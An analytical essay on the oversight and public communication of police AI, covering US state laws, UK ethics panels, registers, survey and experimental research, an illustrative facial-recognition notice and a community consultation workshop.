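American states have begun to regulate police reports drafted by AI. Under a 2025 Utah law, a report written with generative AI must contain a disclaimer, and the officer must certify that they checked its accuracy. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, also makes police keep the first draft for as long as the final report, so a defence lawyer could find out whether the officer corrected a mistake or signed what the software wrote. The California law protects confidentiality by restricting what suppliers may do with the information police give them.

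Other states have been slower. In New Jersey, some people were still waiting for regulations in September 2026, as News From The States reported.

Some cities require elected officials to approve surveillance technology before police buy or use it. In Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco, police normally have to explain what a system does and propose rules for its use before the officials vote. This gives the public a say before the decision is made. The 2019 law that set this requirement in San Francisco also banned city departments from using facial recognition.

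Police have sometimes found ways around such laws. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, which has a similar ban, had asked neighbouring forces to run facial recognition searches for them. In 2025 the Post reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network, although a city ordinance restricted facial recognition to searches for specific suspects in violent crimes. The police chief paused the alerts that year. A ban therefore needs to cover results that police get from others, as well as software they own.

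Elected officials can also overrule their advisers. In 2023 San Diego's privacy board unanimously opposed a police plan for streetlight cameras with licence-plate readers, but the city council approved it. In 2024 San Francisco voters allowed police to try new surveillance technology for a year before they need an approved policy. Both decisions were democratically legitimate, but they show that local approval protects privacy only as far as voters and councillors want it to.

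In Toronto, a civilian board that includes city councillors and appointed members oversees the police. The board adopted an AI policy in 2022, after officers had tried Clearview AI without the board's knowledge. The policy sorts systems into five levels of risk and forbids those at the highest level, such as tools for indiscriminate mass surveillance. The police chief needs the board's approval for high-risk and moderate-risk systems, and must report on how they work. But the police assess risk first, so the board may never vote on a system they rate too low.

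### Cambridgeshire's panel and the limits of advice

An advisory panel may be set up only after police have started using AI, as happened in Cambridgeshire. On 14 August 2026, the Cambridgeshire Police and Crime Commissioner, an elected official who oversees the local force, invited experts in fields such as AI, law and information security to join the county's first AI ethics panel. Before the panel launched, police had already scanned 56,000 faces in Peterborough in their first use of facial recognition (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). They had also started a pilot in which residents report some non-emergency crimes to an AI system (Elworthy, 2026, *Cambridgeshire Police launches AI crime reporting system*).

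Elworthy (2026), in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*, reported the panel's launch on 15 November. The panel can still examine both systems and advise on later ones, but it can't make the force follow its advice. The commissioner's office will record the panel's feedback and monitor any resulting actions. The commissioner can demand explanations from the chief constable and, as a last resort, remove him, but can't direct police operations. The government plans to abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028, so the panel will need someone else to report to.

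The commissioner left the panel's terms of reference in draft so that its members could improve them. They could ask to see every system before it goes live, to publish their advice, and to receive written reasons whenever the force rejects it. These changes would make the panel harder to ignore, though it would still have no veto.

In Bedfordshire, an AI advisory panel is meant to review AI before police deploy it, and the commissioner expects the chief constable to have "due regard" to its advice, according to Bedford Independent's *Monthly column*. However, the Bedfordshire Police and Crime Commissioner's draft *Terms of reference AI advisory panel* also asks members to help the force with public communications and to "challenge misinformation". Members may find it difficult to judge a facial recognition scheme impartially while helping police explain it to the public.

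The longest-running example is a committee of independent experts that had advised West Midlands Police for five years by 2024. Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible* (2024) credits the committee with transforming the understanding of responsible police AI and recommends it as a model for the country. Marion Oswald, who chaired the committee, was one of the researchers, so the assessment isn't entirely independent.

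The committee made a difference in 2020. Wired reported that it unanimously opposed further work on software for predicting who would commit gun and knife crime. The developers had found a coding error that made the predictions look much more accurate than they were, and they had to explain it to outsiders who had no stake in finishing the project.

The committee had no chance to review Copilot when West Midlands staff used it without authorisation in 2025, because staff do not submit unauthorised tools for ethical review. To find such uses, an outside body would need the power to inspect the force's computers and question its staff.

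## Can communication and public involvement reduce the worries?

Communication can correct mistaken ideas about police AI, but there is little evidence that it reduces well-founded worries. In a French survey, a 150-word explanation sharply raised confidence in predictive policing, although many respondents supported the software for a purpose it didn't have. In experiments, explanations have not helped people tell good advice from bad. Public involvement can bring out objections that police and engineers miss, but cases where it changed what police did are hard to find.

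### Informing people or winning them over

A police force may want people to know how it uses AI, to trust a system only as far as its safeguards justify, or simply to support the force. Often one message serves all three aims. A shopper who fears that cameras store every face may worry less after learning that the software erases most facial templates immediately. If this is true, she is better informed, her trust is justified, and the force has gained her support.

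Informing the public conflicts with winning its support when the facts are unwelcome. Suppose a force discovers that its officers accept almost every AI alert without checking it. Publishing this would inform people and lower their trust to a sensible level, but the force would lose support. If managers judge their communication by how many people approve of the system, they have a reason to withhold the finding.

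*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "appropriate trust" for trust that is neither too high nor too low. The invented figures below show why measuring support alone can mislead. They compare leaflets about two police forces, and only one of the forces has safeguards that work.

| | Trust in the force with working safeguards | Trust in the force without them |
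|---|---|---|
| Before any leaflet | 50% | 50% |
| After a leaflet that only reassures | 70% | 70% |
| After a leaflet that gives each force's test results | 65% | 30% |

The reassuring leaflet increases support for both forces, but readers still can't tell which one deserves more trust. The leaflet with test results creates a 35-point gap in favour of the force that does. Measuring only whether trust had risen would wrongly favour the reassuring leaflet.

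### What 52 experts recommend

UNICRI's *Decoding Transparency* (2026) gives police detailed advice on how to talk about AI. The institute held 48 interviews with 52 people across Europe, the Americas, Africa, Asia and Oceania. Most were specialists in policing, human rights, public relations, sociology or political science. The interviewers asked for their views on the hypothetical crowd-monitoring system that masks people in its footage.

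UNICRI advises police to start communicating with the public well before a system goes live and to continue for as long as they use it. Early notice gives people a chance to influence decisions about the system. Once a force has signed a contract and trained its staff, it can still inform the public, but far fewer decisions remain open to consultation.

The advice is to give most people a plain account of what an AI system is for, its benefits and risks, what happens to their data and what rights they have. Experts also need performance figures, data sources and details of oversight. A police force can serve both groups with a short sign that leads to a longer explanation and then to the technical documents. UNICRI also recommends using print, broadcasts and meetings as well as websites, to reach people who are rarely online.

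UNICRI wants police to tell positive, truthful stories about how AI supports public safety while being open about its limitations. A truthful story can still mislead by leaving out relevant facts, for example if a force announces hundreds of arrests from facial recognition without mentioning that officers might have found many of the same people anyway.

UNICRI also tells police to admit mistakes, correct them and rely on oversight bodies. It asks for quick and accurate answers, which is difficult when a force doesn't yet know what happened. Fargo police and West Midlands Police both gave early accounts of their mistakes that they later had to correct. They would have done better to say they were still investigating and give a date for a full answer.

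Some information has to stay secret. UNICRI advises police to say what they can't disclose and why, while still publishing the system's purpose, rules and safeguards. A force can explain which offences put someone on a watchlist without revealing who is on it. Suppliers may also want secrecy, so UNICRI recommends writing transparency clauses into their contracts.

This advice is sensible, but it rests mainly on what specialists expect to work. People who work in public relations may overestimate what good communication can achieve, and police officers may not realize how a notice looks to someone who distrusts the police. The wider project included experiments on public perceptions, but UNICRI drew the findings primarily from the interviews. A police force could measure the effect on the public by sending different notices to randomly chosen households, then testing what people understood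 and how they felt.

Distrust of the speaker also limits how much any message can reassure people. UNICRI cites a survey of about 34,000 people in 28 countries in which 70% worried that leaders and institutions intentionally mislead the public. People with this worry may dismiss even a well-written leaflet as propaganda. UNICRI accepts in its announcement of the study, *New Report Available! Decoding Transparency* (2026), that communication alone is not enough and that police must also listen.

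### A 150-word explanation in France

The French survey of 2018 seems to show that a short text is enough to reduce the worries. *Social Acceptance*, part of a report by UNICRI and INTERPOL, describes the survey, in which researchers from an interior ministry institute, a university in Lyon and two police colleges questioned more than 2,000 people. Respondents gave their views on predictive policing before and after reading a 150-word explanation, and confidence in police use of it rose from 59% to 87%.

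This is an increase of 28 percentage points, although the article calls it a 28% increase. In relative terms, the share of confident people grew by 47%, from 59% to 87%. More respondents also agreed that predictive policing could prevent crime, and more disagreed that it threatens civil liberties.

A before-and-after comparison can't show which part of the explanation persuaded people. Their views might have shifted just as far in the other direction if they had read 150 words about biased arrest records. Some may also have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for.

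A more serious problem with treating the result as a success for public understanding is that 44% of respondents in the survey justified predictive policing as a way to fight terrorism, which is not its real purpose. *Predictive Policing in France* (2024), a report by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that wants a ban, describes programs that French forces had tried. PredVol assessed the risk of car theft, and PAVED assessed the risk of car theft or burglary.

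Respondents may also have trusted the software too much. In the survey, 59% (coincidentally the same share as were confident at the start) would accept an identity check based solely on its output. This is troubling because predictive policing can send officers to a place without any evidence about the people there.

*Social Acceptance* suggests that terrorist attacks in France between 2015 and 2018 may have made people more accepting. The attacks came before both sets of answers, so they can't explain the rise by themselves, but they may have made people easier to persuade.

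The survey also found that people preferred to get information from the government or an independent authority rather than from academics or companies. A police force might therefore improve public understanding more by publishing an outside body's assessment than by writing its own explanations more clearly.

The authorities abandoned PredVol in 2017 or 2018 and put PAVED on hold in 2019, even though confidence was high among people who had read the explanation. La Quadrature du Net complains that the public received little information about such systems and had little chance to debate them.

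### Knowledge and perceived fairness

Teaching people about AI may affect their support for police use of it by changing how fair they think it is. The newsletter PromptPlay summarises a study in which knowing more about AI increased support only if it also made people see the technology as fairer. The newsletter doesn't name the study, but it is very likely *Examining public support for AI in policing* (2025), an article on perceived procedural justice that Guler (2026) lists in his CV as joint work with Kula and Boke.

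According to PromptPlay, people supported police AI more if they expected it to be neutral and trustworthy and thought citizens would have a say in its use. Concerns about dignity and respect made no significant difference, perhaps because people see AI as a tool and don't expect courtesy from it.

A later study by the same researchers seems to contradict the finding about knowledge. For *Predictors of public support for AI in policing*, Guler, Kula and Boke surveyed 583 people in three north-eastern US states and found that those who knew more about AI were more supportive. They also examined confidence in the police, media use and feelings about AI, but not perceived fairness.

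That omission could explain the difference. Suppose knowledge affects support only through perceived fairness. If one extra point of knowledge raises perceived fairness by 0.4 points, and each point of fairness raises support by 0.5 points, then one extra point of knowledge raises support by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points. Knowledge would then correctly appear to predict support in a study that leaves fairness out, and correctly show no additional effect in a study that measures it.

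The same calculation applies when perceived fairness falls. A lesson on how arrest records reflect where officers choose to patrol might lower perceived fairness by 0.4 points, and support would then fall by 0.2. People would be better informed, but a police force that wanted only support would have reason not to give the lesson.

The survey questioned 583 people at a single point in time, so it can't show that knowledge came before support. People who already like police AI may read more about it. Feelings about AI predicted support, but beliefs about it did not. The researchers suggest that engagement which addresses emotions and practical uses may work better than information alone. A police force could use such engagement to answer real fears, or equally to win support without telling people much.

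### Explanations and labels that did not help

Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether explanations produce appropriate trust. Their participants were 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no experience of predictive policing. They saw an AI assistant select a likely crime hotspot on a map, with or without an explanation.

The explanations were much fuller than a typical public notice. They gave the system's confidence in its prediction, the main factors behind it and how much each one counted, a similar past case, and what information the system might lack. Participants also read notes like those in an officer's diary, which gave them another basis for choosing a hotspot.

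No form of explanation helped people to trust the system appropriately, and participants often looked for confirmation of what they already believed. Retired officers showed extra trust after an explanation in both text and pictures, but this could easily be due to chance, since only about three of them saw each version. The 180 other participants showed no benefit, which is better evidence and fits the earlier Dutch experiment by Selten and colleagues, in which explanations made no significant difference to serving officers' trust.

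Other research on explanations is mixed. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a study in which visual explanations helped people use a machine's recommendations more appropriately, and others in which explanations led people to rely on AI too much. In one experiment they cite, people's trust in an AI agent was appropriate more often when the agent disclosed possible bias in its data or algorithms than when it gave an honest account of its abilities or described how it made decisions. Police who want to help people judge a system might therefore say where it is likely to fail before they explain how it works.

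These experiments tested people who had to use the advice. A passer-by who reads a sign about facial recognition can't accept or reject a match. She needs the information mainly to decide whether to avoid the camera, object or complain, so an explanation could help her even if it didn't improve an officer's decisions.

Disclosing that a police operator is a chatbot can reduce approval. In *To whom am I speaking?*, an experiment on reporting crime online, participants read an invented chat between a victim and a police operator. Some were told that the operator was human and others that it was a chatbot. The chats were identical, but participants consistently preferred the human operator and thought the human's explanations were clearer. Their ratings of the operator's neutrality and treatment of the victim did not differ significantly.

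A force that hid its use of a chatbot would therefore probably get better ratings, but it would be deceiving people who had just been victims of crime. The experiment suggests that police could improve ratings more honestly by attending after a report, since participants responded better when police attended than when they only recorded the crime.

### Registers that few forces use

A public register lists the AI systems an organisation uses and explains what each is for. In the UK, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out how public bodies should publish this information. Jorgensen and colleagues report that it became mandatory for central government departments in December 2024, but not for police forces. By 2025, forces had published only two records.

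Those two records are a poor guide to how many forces use AI, since every force was already using data analytics in 2023. Forces have published few entries mainly because nobody requires them to. The operational independence of British police is no reason to keep the register voluntary. It means that ministers don't direct how police carry out their work, but Parliament can bind forces by law, as it does on data protection.

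Forces also have practical reasons to limit what they disclose. UNICRI names confidentiality, supplier restrictions, limited resources and organisational culture as common obstacles to transparency. A small force may have nobody with time to write and update entries. It may also worry that publishing first will attract criticism that silent forces avoid.

A register is most useful to people whose job includes scrutinising the police. If an entry had disclosed that police were searching passport photographs with facial recognition, the Information Commissioner could have investigated years before journalists revealed the practice. Councillors could compare what neighbouring forces use, and a defence lawyer could check whether software contributed to a client's arrest.

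However, a register can only list the systems a force knows about. West Midlands Police could not have listed Copilot when its chief constable didn't know that staff were using it. The force also needs to keep each entry up to date. Essex Police last deployed live facial recognition more than six months before the public learned that the force had paused it, and a register that still showed the system as active would have misinformed people throughout that time.

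### A notice for an invented deployment

Few passers-by will look up a register, so they need to see the key information on the street. The notice below is for a fictional force and uses invented figures.

> Police facial recognition cameras are in use here today from 10am to 4pm. Northmoor Police are looking for 600 people wanted for violent or sexual offences. The cameras scan everyone who passes, but you can avoid them by using Mill Lane, and we will not stop you for doing so. When the software suggests a match, an officer compares the faces and decides whether to speak to you. Superintendent Jane Marlow approved this operation and is responsible for it. If the software finds no match, it deletes your facial data at once. We delete the data behind a match within 24 hours, unless we need it for an investigation or a complaint, and we keep ordinary video for 31 days. Only officers and staff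 who need it for this operation, an investigation or a complaint can see what we keep, except that the supplier's engineers may see it during a repair, and we record what they open. This year the cameras scanned 400,000 faces and the software suggested 50 matches, of which five were wrong. Officers noticed three of these errors on screen and stopped two people by mistake. We don't know how many wanted people the cameras missed. You can complain by speaking to any officer here, calling 101 or writing to our complaints team. If you want us to keep the data behind a match, you need to tell us within 24 hours. You can also complain to the Information Commissioner about how we use your data.

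The error rate is the hardest part to write fairly. The software made five errors among 400,000 faces, or one in 80,000, and a force that wanted support might print only that. An opponent might print only that one match in ten was wrong. Both figures are correct. A passer-by can use the first to judge how likely the software is to flag her wrongly, and an officer can use the second to judge how much to doubt an alert. Neither figure measures how often officers stopped the wrong person, because they rejected three of the five false matches before making a stop. If they stopped everyone else the software matched, two of those 47 stops were mistakes, or about 4%.

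The notice gives counts because a percentage would suggest more certainty than so few matches can support. With five errors in 50 matches, the long-run share of wrong matches could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%. The force should publish more detail elsewhere, including whether the errors mainly affected one ethnic group.

Readers also can't check some of the promises in a notice. If engineers can open the video without leaving a record, the sentence about suppliers is false, however clearly it is written. Flock had to admit that some of its public statements about federal access were inaccurate. An outside inspector should therefore compare the notice with the access logs and publish any differences.

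A notice also gives people little choice. A market trader can't take another route to avoid the camera, and passers-by may already have walked past the camera by the time they read the sign beside it. A notice can include instructions for complaining, but it can't replace a discussion about whether the cameras should be there.

### Thirty people judge thirteen uses

Jorgensen and colleagues organised such a discussion about police AI in general, at a one-day UK workshop with 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics. The participants split into six mixed groups, which changed after the morning session. They considered 13 uses of AI, with particular attention to racial bias, and had a short information sheet on each.

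The groups could rate a use as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable. Medium risk meant that police should use AI in that way only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Not every group rated every use. The table gives the ratings for eight uses.

| Use of AI | Low risk | Medium risk | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
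| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Predicting crime hotspots | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Classifying or summarising reports | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A virtual assistant for the public | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The researchers write that participants rejected the top three uses in the table outright. The ratings fully support this only for predicting reoffending. Most groups that rated the tool for predicting victims would have allowed it under strict conditions. The three uses had an average rating worse than medium risk, which falls short of outright rejection.

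Participants objected to predicting reoffending at all and doubted that a risk score would prevent any crime. They suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or work. With hotspot prediction, they accepted planning where to send officers but objected to relying on arrest records and to treating more arrests as a success. A better algorithm might satisfy the critics of hotspot prediction, but not those who thought police shouldn't score individuals at all.

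Participants accepted live facial recognition only for serious crime, not for offences such as cannabis use. They also wanted checks on who was on the watchlist and where police put the cameras, since police can still concentrate perfectly accurate software on one community. A survey asking only whether people supported facial recognition would have missed these conditions.

Human control came up throughout the discussion. Groups were more willing to accept tools that gave officers information than tools that might in effect decide for them. They also asked whether AI would save any time once someone had checked its work properly. For the virtual assistant, they wanted a way to reach a human operator and a clear warning not to report crimes through it. In Cambridgeshire Police's pilot, by contrast, residents report some non-emergency crimes to an AI system.

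Most participants came through the networks of the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme to reduce racial disparities in policing, so they were not a representative sample of the public. The organisers invited about 45 people, 35 registered and 30 came. About half belonged to ethnic minorities. One participant said that young people's voices were missing. The researchers acknowledge that people who refuse to work with the police were also absent, and that these may include members of the communities policing has harmed most.

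The setting may also have affected the answers. Some community representatives hesitated at first because they lacked technical knowledge, while police officers who knew just as little about AI spoke more readily. Every group considered the uses in the same order, so tiredness or an earlier argument could have influenced later ratings. The researchers didn't record the conversations, which let people speak freely but left only the worksheets and the organisers' memories to analyse. One of the researchers was also working as a contractor for the Metropolitan Police.

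Even so, the workshop casts doubt on the idea that outsiders worry because they don't understand police work. Its participants were more accepting of AI than the 40 Police Scotland officers and staff interviewed for a similar study. Those interviewees were averse to facial recognition and to predicting individuals' risk.

### What a citizens' panel would add

A citizens' panel is usually a group of members of the public chosen to reflect the wider population. They hear from experts, discuss the evidence and make recommendations. Examples include the CETaS study's 33-person panel on automated data sharing for national security and the Ada Lovelace Institute's Citizens' Biometrics Council, which deliberated on facial recognition.

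A panel like this can show what people think after they have had time to learn about a subject, which is useful when a third of the public has never heard of handheld facial recognition. It is less likely than the workshop to include someone who knows from experience how a stop or a police database affects a particular community. On a panel of 33, a group that makes up 3% of the population would have one member on average, and often none. A force that wants both kinds of knowledge could hold a citizens' panel and make sure people from the most affected groups give evidence to it.

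Neither the workshop nor the national security panel had a decision to make. Jorgensen and colleagues designed their method for use while a force is still considering an idea, but they don't report that any force dropped or changed a system afterwards. The panel was part of a research project and had no police system to approve or refuse.

Essex Police later paused its facial recognition cameras because of a study of the software's performance. Jorgensen and colleagues report that the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's revised facial recognition policy in April 2026 because the court found that it placed enough limits on officers. The workshop could have helped police decide what to test or which limits to write into policy, but there is no sign that it did.

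### Does consultation only legitimise decisions already made?

Critics of consultation argue that police ask for views after making up their minds, then cite the discussion as evidence of consent. Events in Britain give this some support. Police had used live facial recognition for more than five years before the Home Office opened its consultation on a new legal framework in 2025. Cambridgeshire's ethics panel began work after the force had scanned 56,000 faces. By then a force has spent money and made public promises, which makes it harder to accept that people might reject the technology.

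Jorgensen and colleagues say that no police force, supplier or policymaker should cite their workshop as support for adopting a technology or as evidence of having consulted communities. Someone could easily quote the finding that participants were "broadly open" to AI and omit the conditions they attached.

Community groups and public officials can draw different lessons from the same evidence. Jorgensen and colleagues cite interviews about a crime prediction algorithm in Chicago, in which community groups used evidence of bias to argue for liberation and healing, while public officials used it to defend existing arrangements. If officials also write the summary of a consultation, it may include only their interpretation.

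A consultation can be genuine even if the plan stays the same. People may agree with the plan, or an elected body may have considered their objections and overruled them. If people refuse to take part, police and suppliers will settle the details by themselves. In the workshop, community representatives raised problems that a technical review could miss, such as a tendency to see Black women as less vulnerable, which could distort software that predicts who needs protection.

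A police force can make its good faith easier to check by saying before a consultation which decisions are still open and who will make them. If it has already bought the cameras, it should say so and ask only about the watchlist, the locations and the rules for deleting data. Afterwards it should publish each recommendation, say whether it accepts it, and explain why. UNICRI similarly advises police to explain why they can't adopt a suggestion and to remain willing to change course.

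The workshop's condition on serious crime would be a good test of whether a police force acts on public concerns. The force would have to either remove people wanted for minor offences from its watchlist, which anyone could check by comparing the published categories before and after, or explain why finding those people justified scanning everyone else. A promise to "take concerns into account" would not commit it to doing either.

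A duty to reply to a panel in public is easier to justify than the veto over systems that some critics would give it. A veto would guarantee the panel influence, but 30 invited people have no mandate to overrule an elected council or Parliament, and the organisers could shape the result by choosing whom to invite. A duty to reply leaves the decision with officials whom voters or courts can hold responsible, and it gives journalists and opponents a written reason to challenge. It also fits CENTRIC's finding that people said accountability would do more than explanation to earn their trust.
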